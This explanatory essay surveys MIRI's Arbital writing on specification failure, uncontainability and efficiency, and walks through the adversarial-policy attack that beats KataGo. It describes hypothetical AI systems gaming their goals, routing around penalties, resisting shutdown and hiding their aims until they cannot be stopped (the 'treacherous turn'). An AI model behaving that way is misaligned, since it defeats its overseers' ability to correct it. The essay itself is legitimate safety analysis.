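# Unforeseeable strategies and efficiency as preconditions for specification failure in MIRI's writing

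## What are the failures, and what did MIRI mean by an advanced agent?

A specification failure occurs when an AI system does well on the goal its designers gave it but badly on the goal they had in mind. The designers specify something they can measure, such as the number of smiles a camera records, because they expect that pursuing it will bring about something harder to measure, such as happy people. The system then finds a way to produce smiles without making people happy. Machine learning researchers call a closely related behaviour reward hacking. Between 2015 and 2017, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote essays classifying such failures. He linked them to "advanced agents", roughly meaning AI systems whose abilities create new safety problems.

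### Where the essays come from

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For most of its history, MIRI worked on the theory of alignment, the problem of getting a highly capable AI to do what its builders intend. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it expected to prioritize policy and communications over research from then on.

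The essays appeared on Arbital, a website that its makers conceived as a successor to Wikipedia, with special tools for explanation and discussion. In December 2016, two members of its team were still proposing it as a common meeting place for a community whose conversations had scattered (alexei and Eric B, 2016, *Arbital as single conversational locus*). It did not catch on, and the project ended in 2017. Yudkowsky wrote about 250,000 words there, mostly on alignment, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, an announcement by the team that runs the LessWrong forum. Nate Soares of MIRI and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also wrote for the site.

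By the 2020s the old Arbital site loaded slowly or not at all, and it accepted no new accounts. The LessWrong team therefore worked with MIRI to copy the public pages into LessWrong's wiki. The pages were in place by 20 February 2025, when the team posted a reading list titled *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*. Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI endorsed that selection. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, also hosts an older mirror of the Arbital pages.

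The texts are working notes with no set reading order, and several are unfinished. The page on edge instantiation has blanks where probability estimates belong, and the list of advanced-agent properties ends in a series of headings. The arguments rest mostly on thought experiments, and Yudkowsky calls edge instantiation a "hypothesized" problem.

### The four failures

The most general of the four is the unforeseen maximum, in which the option that scores highest under the stated goal is one the designers did not imagine and do not want. In the standard example, programmers tell an AI to produce smiles, expecting it to do so by making people happy. The AI could produce far more smiles by converting all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces, which would leave no happy people.

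Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* has a semi-formal version. Let U be the AI's utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and let V be the programmer's own standard of what is good. The programmer runs through the plans he can think of, a set called Π_N, and finds that plan π₁ has the highest expected score on U. Since π₁ is also good by V, building an AI that maximises U looks like a fine idea. But the AI searches a different set of plans, Π_M. That set contains π₁, and it also contains a plan π₀ that the programmer never considered, for which

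E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁]

where E[U | π] is the score on U to expect if the AI carries out plan π. The inequality alone is harmless, since an AI might surprise its makers with something better than they had hoped for. It becomes a failure when π₀ does much less good by V than π₁, or does outright harm.

The essay also gives a real example from the 2009 Singularity Summit, where the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that the best goal for an AI was to maximise its gain in compressing sensory data, that is, to keep discovering regularities that let it describe its observations more briefly. He expected this to lead to science and art. In the question period Yudkowsky suggested an easier way to meet the goal, which was to build a device that encrypts long, highly regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The data look random until the key arrives and become almost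 perfectly compressible afterwards, so the score is enormous even though nobody has learned anything. Yudkowsky found π₀ from the audience, with no AI involved. The definition compares the set of plans a designer considered with the set the AI will search, and the AI's intelligence matters only through the size of that second set.

Edge instantiation adds a claim about where the unforeseen maximum will lie. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Edge instantiation*, argues that for most goals anyone might write down, the best-scoring option is at an extreme of the option space, the set of plans a system can find and carry out. He traces the smiley faces to a suggestion by Bill Hibbard, an early writer on AI safety, that AIs learn from pictures of smiling people to make humans smile. If the only problem were that "smile" is ambiguous, the AI might settle on any of the many things that resemble a smile, and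 some of those would be fine. But the AI also maximises the number of smiles. With a fixed stock of matter, halving the material in each face doubles the number of faces, so the AI makes each face as small as it can be while still qualifying as a smile. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximising some features of a solution tends to drive the unconstrained features to extreme values. By the same logic, an AI that maximised human safety would reduce human freedom to nothing.

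Capping the goal does not obviously help. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI has to fill a cauldron, and its goal scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Extra water adds nothing to the score, but the AI can still go to extremes to make success more certain. It can raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that refill the cauldron over and over, in case one of them breaks down or somebody removes some water.

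Edge instantiation is thus only one kind of unforeseen maximum. Suppose the owner of a delivery robot tells it to take the fastest route, and it drives across a flower bed the owner forgot about. The owner did not foresee or want this, but nothing about the route is extreme. Yudkowsky places the unforeseen maximum within a wider class that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named "perverse instantiation", in which an AI meets the criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions.

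The third failure, the nearest unblocked strategy, occurs when designers forbid an unwanted plan and the system adopts a similar one that the prohibition does not cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Its programmers make it more capable, and it starts planning to give people heroin. They catch this in time and add a penalty of 100 points for administering heroin. After its next gain in intelligence, the AI turns to cocaine. The programmers penalise every drug on the schedule of prohibited drugs, and the AI considers inventing one that is not listed. They then penalise forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it. When they extend the penalty to machines, it plans to pay humans to do it, and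 then to run an advertising campaign persuading people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty it returns to helping landladies, and the problem seems solved. By the time the AI thinks of altering human brains to release large amounts of their own natural opiates, it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will.

In each round, the AI's current goal Uᵢ has its maximum at some plan Xᵢ that the humans dislike. They add a penalty Pᵢ that excludes Xᵢ, which produces a new goal Uᵢ₊₁, and the behaviour looks acceptable. Then the option space grows, and the new maximum Xᵢ₊₁ is very similar to Xᵢ, changed just enough to escape the penalty. The story assumes favourable conditions for the programmers, who read every plan before the AI acts on it and succeed in editing its goal every time but the last. Arbital compares this to how businesses often respond when a government outlaws a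 profitable practice, by moving to a similar practice that just stays within the letter of the law.

One commenter on the essay accepted the mechanism but doubted that it would matter much. The commenter argued that reasonable people would never build a system that maximises something and rules out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because such a design is hopeless for many other reasons. This objection is about what engineers will choose to build, so the mechanism would still apply to any system that does work this way.

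The fourth failure is a context disaster, in which a system that behaved well with few options behaves badly once it becomes more capable or gains more options. Arbital's *Context disaster* illustrates it with another AI whose programmers train it to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its assigned work well, so it pleases everybody. When it gets control of some simple robots, it learns that tickling works too, and the programmers patch its goal to rule that out. Later it discovers that heroin would also produce smiles, but by then it understands its programmers well enough to know that they would change its goal if it tried this. It therefore behaves well until nobody can stop it. Apart from the patch, its goal has stayed much the same throughout.

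The essay responds to a popular reassurance that we can test an AI in a confined setting and release it only if it behaves well, which the philosopher John Danaher called the "safety test objection". It compares testing to drawing samples from a barrel. An observer can learn a good deal from them about later samples from the same barrel, but they guarantee nothing about a different barrel. A weak AI with few options and a strong AI with many are like different barrels, even if both have the same goal.

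Arbital divides context disasters into three classes. In "more options, more problems", the plan that best meets the goal is a good one among the narrow set available during development, but a bad one once a wider set is available. In a "treacherous turn", the AI works out that its goal differs from what its programmers want, and hides the difference while they can still interfere. "Revving into the red" covers every other case in which heavy optimisation pushes some part of the system into strange behaviour. LessWrong's reading list explains context disasters with a more recent term, "misgeneralization".

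The first class has the same form as the unforeseen maximum, in which the AI searches a wider set of plans than the programmer thought of. In this class, the AI has a wider set of plans available after testing than it had during testing. Arbital distinguishes the two ideas for two reasons. A context disaster can occur when a system has learned its goal from data, so that no programmer wrote the goal down or reasoned about it. And a designer can overlook a maximum without having tested anything, as Schmidhuber did. The nearest unblocked strategy often leads to a context disaster, because a patch that works for the AI's current options may fail when it gains new ones.

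### "Advanced" as a placeholder

All four essays refer to advanced agents, and Yudkowsky deliberately left the term undefined. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls "advanced" a "metasyntactic placeholder" in its introduction, which is programmers' jargon for a stand-in name like "foo". It refers to AI systems powerful enough that special safety methods become relevant and that they could decide the course of large events. A system might become advanced in several ways, such as learning subjects nobody built into it or understanding people well enough to manipulate them, so there is no single list of necessary and sufficient conditions. Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid disputes over what counts as real intelligence. He does not care whether anyone calls a program intelligent if it is building a Dyson sphere, a shell around a star that captures its energy.

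Resistance to an off switch is the clearest example of how the placeholder gets filled. Yudkowsky judged that the machine-learning algorithms of the time were nowhere near resisting someone who pressed one. To resist, an AI would have to know that it is a computer with an off switch and that it is less likely to reach its goals once it is off. It would also have to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses actions by the outcomes it expects from them, and to reason this way across many subjects at once. Resistance to shutdown becomes a problem when an AI has both this awareness and this general consequentialist reasoning, so each is an advanced-agent property. The list as a whole is an attempt to match abilities to the problems they bring.

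Yudkowsky (2017), in *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes sufficiently advanced AIs as those with enough advanced-agent properties that people need to start doing alignment. If "advanced" means this, the statement that advanced agents bring alignment problems is close to true by definition. To learn anything from it, one has to ask which particular properties a given failure needs. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki has a page for this exercise, *Distinguish which advanced-agent properties lead to the foreseeable difficulty*.

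Arbital sorts the properties into two groups. Absolute-threshold properties matter regardless of where humans fall on the same scale. They include consequentialism, general intelligence, self-improvement, large gains in capability beyond what anyone has tested, and awareness of the wider world, such as an AI knowing that it runs on hardware and that the internet connects to more hardware.

Relative-threshold properties compare a system with people. Two of them, cognitive uncontainability and efficiency, recur throughout the essays. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when humans cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind, and efficient when humans can neither predict the direction of its errors nor improve on its plans. Whether a system has either property depends partly on which people it is compared with. For example, an expert might be able to foresee and correct a chess program's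 moves when a novice could not.

The essays are inconsistent about which group of properties matters for the four failures. The list of properties places the nearest unblocked strategy under consequentialism and context disasters under large gains in capability, both of which are absolute properties. But Yudkowsky also argues that designers cannot check for edge instantiation in their heads because advanced agents search larger spaces than humans do, and he calls the problem "much less severe for nonadvanced agents". A commenter on the list raised a similar difficulty about efficiency, saying that Yudkowsky often describes problems as hard precisely for agents that are not yet efficient, above all in predicting human behaviour, but elsewhere writes as though the concern were with extremely powerful agents. This leaves the question of whether a system would still fail in these four ways if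 people could foresee everything it might do, predict its mistakes and think of better plans than it can.

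## When can humans not foresee an agent's strategies?

A cognitively uncontainable agent has more possible strategies than people can hold in mind, so they cannot say precisely what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on where it acts and who is watching. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a powerful chess program playing against a novice. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but he has no such trouble outside the game, because he knows the program will not reach out and upset the pieces.

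The novice can be confident about the wider world without understanding the program's thinking, because the program has no arm and no way of getting one, so its skill at chess is useless there. People can therefore contain an agent that far outclasses them, provided its option space is small enough for them to survey. The observer's tools matter as well as his skill, since a novice with a second copy of the program may be able to run it and read off the next move.

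### Surprise from superior ability

When people cannot foresee an agent's strategies, the usual reason is that the agent is better at the task than they are. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean unpredictability, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's account of the episode, from which he concluded that extrapolation breaks down once there are intelligences greater than our own.

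The argument for this uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Suppose a woman could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position. She could then play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves herself. So if she cannot play that well, she cannot predict all of its moves. Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built a program that outplayed them.

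Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises the argument to say that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones, on two conditions: the domain is too complicated for perfect play, and the predictor has no help from a machine. One reader questioned whether the second condition is needed. The reader argued that a person could in principle work through all of Deep Blue's computations on paper and predict every move, so perhaps Deep Blue is only faster than humans and not better. This argument holds if time is unlimited, so the principle is partly about time. But the reader also granted that the calculation would take an unfeasibly long time, and a chess player has limited time to move. Even a person who can run a copy of the program learns only what it does in the positions she gives it.

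### Surprise from an unfamiliar kind of search

Yudkowsky points out that an AI less competent than humans overall could still surprise them by searching a part of the space of strategies that humans have difficulty handling. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

The Deep Blue argument does not cover a weak program, because someone who could predict its moves would gain only the ability to play as badly as it does. When an engineer fails to predict such a program, it is because she and the program come up with candidate plans in different ways. An engineer tends to start from designs that have worked before. A program that makes random variations and keeps whatever scores best does not favor familiar designs, so some of what it finds will be designs the engineer would never have considered.

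An unforeseen maximum requires the AI's set of plans to include a high-scoring one that the programmer did not think of. An unusual search method can find such a plan as well as a superior method can. If this kind of uncontainability is enough, a system could produce specification failures while being worse than its designers at almost everything.

### Rich domains

Neither kind of surprise is possible in tic-tac-toe. People who know the basic strategy play perfectly, so even the best possible player can only draw against them, and they can work through every move that player might make. Uncontainability requires a richer domain, roughly one that is too complex to search exhaustively and in which more search keeps finding better options.

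The AI Alignment Forum's wiki page *rich domain* gives a stricter definition with two conditions, both relative to human intelligence. The search space must be too large and irregular for humans to find all the best strategies. Humans also must not be able to easily use the domain's known mechanics to place absolute bounds on what can happen or what an agent could achieve.

Chess is an awkward case for this definition because nobody can search all of it, but its rules guarantee that a bishop will never leave the board. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky imagines "logical" chess, where the universe contains only the board and two players, and the rules are unalterable laws of physics. He denies that this is a rich domain, yet his example of an uncontainable agent is a chess program on the board. The two statements fit together better if richness comes in degrees, and the wiki page ranks domains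 on a spectrum from logical tic-tac-toe through logical chess and logical Go to the human brain, the internet and the real world. People can't list the good strategies in a large search space, but they can still limit the damage if they know any firm bounds.

Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above logical Go on the same spectrum, because a real game takes place in a world full of other things. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess without playing better chess, including annoying the opponent, bribing him with candy, switching the pieces while he is not looking, and sabotaging the cameras so that he seems to have cheated. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe player that turns some of its transistors into a radio, escapes onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. An ordinary tic-tac-toe program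 can neither find nor carry out such a plan, but this means that anyone who treats the game as narrow is relying on facts about the program and its hardware as well as on the rules of tic-tac-toe.

Some strategies would not look workable to people even if they were shown the plan beforehand. Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it knows facts that people do not, and can use them to form strategies that people would not recognise in advance as successful. His example is cooling a house in the eleventh century. Running cool river water over surfaces indoors would have made sense to people then, but a sketch of an air conditioner would not, because nobody knew how pressure relates to heat. Being better at search would not have helped, since a person who came across the diagram by chance would have rejected it.

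### Listing, predicting and bounding

"Unpredictable" can mean that nobody can list an agent's strategies, that nobody can tell which one it will choose, or that nobody can put a limit on how well it will do. Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others.

Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives an example of an agent whose options are easy to list but whose choices are hard to predict. A friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city he does not know. At each intersection the car can turn left, turn right or go straight, and he has no idea which it will do. He is still confident that they will arrive, and would be just as confident if they had started from a different house. He can make this forecast without a map because he believes that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. Similarly,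 when Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, Yudkowsky would guess the same next move for either player, the best one he can see, but he expects Kasparov to win.

How well people can bound what an agent could achieve depends on their knowledge of the domain. Anyone who understands tic-tac-toe knows that no opponent can force a win against correct play, but nobody in the eleventh century could have said how much cooling the best possible device would provide.

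Arbital uses an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue to show that someone can predict the outcome of a game without deriving it from predictions of the moves. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer writes down a probability for every legal move. If there are 20 legal moves and she has no idea which is best, she can give each 5%. RandomBlue chooses its moves by drawing at random from her probabilities, so in any given position she has the same expectations about either player's next move. But she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. She lacks the computing power to follow her move-by-move probabilities through to the end of the game, so her belief about the result has to rest on what she knows about how Deep Blue picks its moves.

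A surprising move shows the difference. Let EU[x] be Deep Blue's estimate of its chance of winning if it plays move x. Leaving ties aside, it plays a move z only if

EU[z] > EU[y] for every other legal move y.

Suppose the observer thought move x was best and considered move z unlikely. When Deep Blue plays z, she learns that it rated z above every other move. She concludes that z is probably much better than she had thought, so she now expects the game to go worse for her. When RandomBlue plays the same unlikely move, she concludes that it randomly picked a bad move, and expects to win sooner.

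A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *seq rerun belief in intelligence* objected that coins behave the same way. Nobody can predict a single fair toss, but over many tosses the share of heads will be close to half, and a coin is presumably not intelligent. The comparison shows that unpredictable steps with a predictable result are not by themselves a sign of intelligence. But the two results are predictable for different reasons. The driver still reaches the airport when a road is closed by taking another one, whereas later tosses do nothing to make up for ten that somebody forced to come up heads.

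Forecasts of the outcome can also go wrong, because they depend on a correct view of the agent's competence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked AI agents to estimate their own chances of completing tasks. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted that they would succeed 77% of the time. An observer who relied on those estimates would have been badly misled, though the result does not show that people would make the same mistake when judging an agent themselves.

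For specification failure, the harder problem is the goal. Designers who build a very capable AI to produce smiles can predict with some confidence that it will produce a great many. In the notation of the unforeseen maximum, they can predict a high score on U, the goal they gave the AI, but they cannot infer from this that the result will be good by V, their own standard. Deep Blue's programmers did not have this problem, because they wanted the program to win at chess and that was the goal they gave it.

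### Move 37 and AlphaZero's chess concepts

The best-known real case of an unforeseen strategy comes from the March 2016 match in Seoul between Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, and Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which won 4–1. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017) reports that AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game shocked the commentators, who went on to describe it with words like "beautiful" and "creative". Lee took 15 minutes to reply. Google DeepMind puts the chance of anyone using the move at 1 in 10,000.

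When AlphaGo played move 37, about 325 of the Go board's 361 points were still empty, and anyone could have listed the possible moves. A person who knew nothing about Go and gave each empty point the same probability would have rated the move about thirty times likelier than AlphaGo's estimate of 1 in 10,000 that a human would play it. Knowledge of how people play Go made the move harder to foresee. The experts had not thought of the strategy behind it, the long tree of replies and counter-replies that made it a good move.

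Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, used AlphaGo's play to illustrate both kinds of uncontainability. Professionals could not predict its moves because it searched more possibilities than they had time to consider. He argued that its play was also strongly uncontainable, on a small scale, because professionals could not see that a move was powerful even when they knew exactly what it was, and sometimes not even afterwards. He granted that surprises in Go are milder than those in the real world because humans fully understand the laws of Go. Go players lack only knowledge of what follows from rules they already know, whereas the air conditioner depends on physics that people in the eleventh century had not discovered.

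Move 37 is better evidence for ordinary uncontainability than for the stronger claim. The commentators came to admire the move, but it is easy to admire a move once the player who made it is winning, so their admiration doesn't show whether they would have recognised its strength beforehand. A fair test would be to show experts the move among several others, without telling them who chose it, and ask them to rate it.

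AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note that this at least partially invalidated what he had written. He now suspected that AlphaGo made many moves that looked stupid but were too clever for humans to understand, and a few that really were stupid. An observer cannot safely reason about an odd move from such a player as she would about one from Deep Blue, because it might be a blunder.

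Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people can learn strategies of this kind. They extracted concepts from the internal representations of AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They did not decide in advance which concepts to look for. They then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters, who first looked for the best moves in a set of positions, then studied the moves AlphaZero preferred, and then tried new positions involving the same concepts. The grandmasters' results improved, so they could learn at least some of the ideas behind moves they had not found unaided.

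Four people are too few to show how often this would work. In the 2025 version, Schut and colleagues also say their method finds "novel yet teachable" concepts. Because the method selects for teachability, it cannot measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people are unable to learn.

Two studies have examined how far the concepts inside chess networks overlap with human ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's representations, which may help explain why grandmasters can make sense of its play when they study it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85%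 accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play. The deeper layers could still be comprehensible, since the concepts that Schut and colleagues taught were not part of human chess knowledge either.

Cognitive uncontainability depends on what people can foresee, so a strategy still counts as unforeseen even if they can explain it afterwards. The explanation may help designers forbid the strategy in future, but it comes too late for them to forbid it the first time.

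### How much does Yampolskiy's proof establish?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has tried to turn Vinge's Principle into an impossibility result. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

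The proof rules out only a person who predicts every decision correctly, so someone who foresaw 99% of a superintelligence's actions would not contradict it. Yampolskiy accepts that people could still do better than random guessing.

Making the same decisions as a system implies being as smart as it only if the conditions that Arbital attaches to Vinge's Principle also hold. A person who runs a copy of the system can make the same decisions without being as intelligent. In a simple enough domain, a person can do this without a copy, as when a child who has learned tic-tac-toe plays it as well as a superintelligence.

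Yampolskiy treats unpredictability as the same thing as cognitive uncontainability, but his proof concerns which action a system will choose. A passenger may be unable to predict which turns a friend will take while driving, even though he can list all the possible turns. Yampolskiy also proposes, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. This does not fit systems that are less competent than people overall but surprise them by searching in an unfamiliar way, a possibility he quotes from Arbital later in the paper.

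He also cites Rice's theorem, from computer science, in support. It implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem applies to stupid programs as much as to clever ones, so it gives no special reason to worry about superior intelligence. It also does not rule out proving that a particular program will behave in a certain way.

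Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability means a 100% safe AI will never be possible, although people can still aim for a safer one. This would follow if safety required people to foresee every action. But a novice playing against a chess program is safe from it without foreseeing any of its moves, because he knows what it cannot do. Yampolskiy would have to show that people can never know what a superintelligence cannot do in the real world.

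The arguments he repeats from Arbital on that point are suggestive, but they support both sides. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and past discoveries of ways to exploit it have often been surprising. People in the tenth century could not have foreseen the methods of the twentieth. On the other hand, people know chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The absence of any sign of alien visitors is also weak evidence against some powers, such as faster-than-light travel, that would have made it easier for aliens to reach us by now.

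## What does it mean for an agent to be efficient relative to humans?

An agent is efficient relative to a group of people when it never makes a mistake that they could have predicted. Efficiency depends on whether those people could do any better than the agent, unlike cognitive uncontainability, which depends on whether they can foresee what it might do. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its strategies, but if one of them could sometimes correctly name a stronger move than the one it had made, Deep Blue was not efficient relative to that programmer.

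Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* distinguishes epistemic efficiency, which is about an agent's estimates, from instrumental efficiency, which is about its plans. Both depend on the domain and on whom the agent is compared with, so a program might be efficient relative to a beginner at chess but not in any other domain. Yudkowsky calls an agent simply "efficient" if it has both kinds relative to all of humanity in every domain, and he thinks such an agent would almost surely be superintelligent.

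### Estimates that nobody can correct

An agent is epistemically efficient relative to some people if they cannot predict the direction of its errors. Yudkowsky's example is a superintelligence that estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Its estimate may not be exact, but nobody should expect to know in advance that it will be 10% too high.

Suppose a superintelligent agent estimates 1.1 × 10⁵⁷ atoms, and an astronomer has reason to think such estimates run 10% high. She divides by 1.1 and gets 10⁵⁷. If her reasoning is sound, the agent should be able to follow it too, and would have divided by 1.1 before answering. So either she is wrong, or the agent missed something she noticed and is not epistemically efficient relative to her.

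In symbols, let x be the true number, a the agent's estimate, and h everything the astronomer can work out, including the estimate itself. The agent is epistemically efficient relative to her if

E[x − a | h] = 0

An agent is efficient relative to a human if the errors in its estimates average to zero across all the cases in which she would have the same information. Individual errors can be enormous, as long as she can't tell from what she knows whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the average were not zero, she could adjust the agent's estimate by that amount and get a better one.

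To meet this condition, the agent must be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that people use. Otherwise, the true hypothesis would sometimes be one that people can consider but the agent cannot, and people would then make better predictions.

The closest everyday analogy to an efficient agent is the price of a heavily traded stock. According to the efficient markets hypothesis, such prices already reflect public information. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody can reliably predict 10% changes in the prices of S&P 500 companies a month ahead. Prices still turn out to be wrong, sometimes very wrong, but people cannot reliably tell beforehand which ones will fall. He is suspicious even of a trader who makes steady profits by selling options, because one bad month may wipe out all the gains. Anyone who claims to outguess an efficient agent deserves at least as much suspicion.

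The comparison to a market price covers only estimates, because a price does not choose between plans. Yudkowsky points out that nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars to set up a market that would design a nuclear power plant so well that no human could name a better design before trading began.

### Plans that nobody can improve

An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to some people if its plan serves its own goal at least as well as the best plan they can think of. In the notation of the unforeseen maximum, U is the agent's utility function and Π_N is the set of plans that people can think of. Leave out any plans that the agent has no means of carrying out. The agent chooses a plan π* for which

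E[U | π*] ≥ E[U | π] for every plan π in Π_N.

This inequality does not include V, the designers' own standard. An instrumentally efficient agent can therefore choose a plan that its designers consider terrible, but they cannot think of a plan that would score higher on the goal they gave it.

Yudkowsky uses the definition to test predictions about what an AI would do. His example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose somebody argues that it would follow plan X, and somebody else thinks of plan Y, which would produce more paperclips. If the AI is efficient, we should expect it not to choose X. We can't conclude that it will choose Y, because there may be a third plan that is better than both.

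If an efficient AI chooses X when people thought Y was better, then either Y had a flaw they missed or X was better than they thought. For example, an efficient AI that runs one paperclip factory instead of first building ten more might know that there isn't enough steel for the others. An ordinary agent might instead have chosen X by mistake, but assuming efficiency rules out that explanation.

The same inference can support a firm prediction about a designer's oversight, because an efficient AI will not miss a harmful shortcut that people can already see. Schmidhuber, for example, proposed rewarding gains in compression. If Yudkowsky's encryption device really would score higher than science and art, an efficient AI would not settle for science and art, since a person has already thought of something better for its goal. An AI that is not efficient might find the device or might overlook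 it.

This inference is safe only if the agent can think of every useful strategy that people can. Yudkowsky knew of no agent like this outside very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe. He thought that even chess programs far stronger than any human did not qualify, because a move that looked like a mistake to an expert might be one. But he advised ordinary players to treat a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient relative to them. In his view, a player who isn't an International Grandmaster with hours to think should assume that an odd-looking move is strong and that he won't find a better one by studying the board.

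Chess programs have become stronger since Yudkowsky wrote this, so it is now harder for an expert to improve on their moves. But this does not show that experts can never do so, because a program could win every game against the world champion and still misjudge a rare kind of position that the champion understands. Go programs have this kind of weakness.

### Why corporations do not qualify

Arbital rejects the claim that corporations are already superintelligences, because outsiders can often see how a corporation could better achieve its own goals. For example, a company's share price commonly rises just after the company fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had known for years was a mistake. The share price can be efficient even when the company is not. Investors who think a share is overpriced can sell it, which brings the price down, but they have no comparable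 way to profit from correcting the chief executive, so the company goes on making the mistake.

Yudkowsky adds that if corporations were instrumentally efficient, people could use them to solve any strategic problem. For example, a contract that tied a company's profits to the quality of a nuclear plant would reliably produce the best design anyone could imagine.

Corporations can still be superhuman at some things. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* contrasts designing an airliner with playing Go. Thousands of people can work on separate parts of an airliner, so Boeing's best design is far better than any one of its engineers could produce alone. But a company the size of Microsoft, entering a Go tournament in 2010, would not have played much better than its best player and would have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft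 design, and that corporations are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee.

The post *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment* argues instead that corporations are a very weak form of superintelligence, and that people could therefore use them to test alignment methods. This proposal does not require corporations to be efficient, because a method that kept a large company to its original purpose would be worth studying even if outsiders could see many of the company's mistakes. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "superintelligence" should mean.

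### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether such a strong program still had exploitable weaknesses. They trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it. It could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position but could not see the network's weights. It started out playing at random, and trained against early versions of KataGo, then later versions, and finally versions that searched further ahead.

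The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. When the researchers added a simple rule that prevented KataGo from passing until doing so could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack against the repaired program and found a much more serious weakness. The new adversary induces KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. Until shortly before the capture, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. Sometimes the estimate drops sharply only one move before it loses the stones.

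More search reduced the problem without removing it. KataGo measures its search in "visits", which are steps through a tree of possible continuations. Wang and colleagues judge KataGo much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move, but the adversary beat the original KataGo at that setting in 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

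Human amateurs beat the adversary, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author whom the paper describes as a Go expert, learned the attack by studying records of the adversary's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, playing without help from a program. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the method to beat several other leading Go programs.

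KataGo is thus superhuman at Go but not efficient relative to humans. It is not epistemically efficient, because someone who knows about the attack can look at a threatened ring and predict that KataGo is overestimating its chances. It is also not instrumentally efficient, because a human in its position could see the danger and play a move to save the ring.

These positions may hardly ever arise in normal play, so KataGo might be close to efficient in ordinary games, and the definition can be applied to that narrower domain. But an opponent has some control over which positions arise, and Pelrine could bring these about on purpose. Efficiency in ordinary games alone would not protect anyone who relied on KataGo against him.

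### Attempts to repair KataGo

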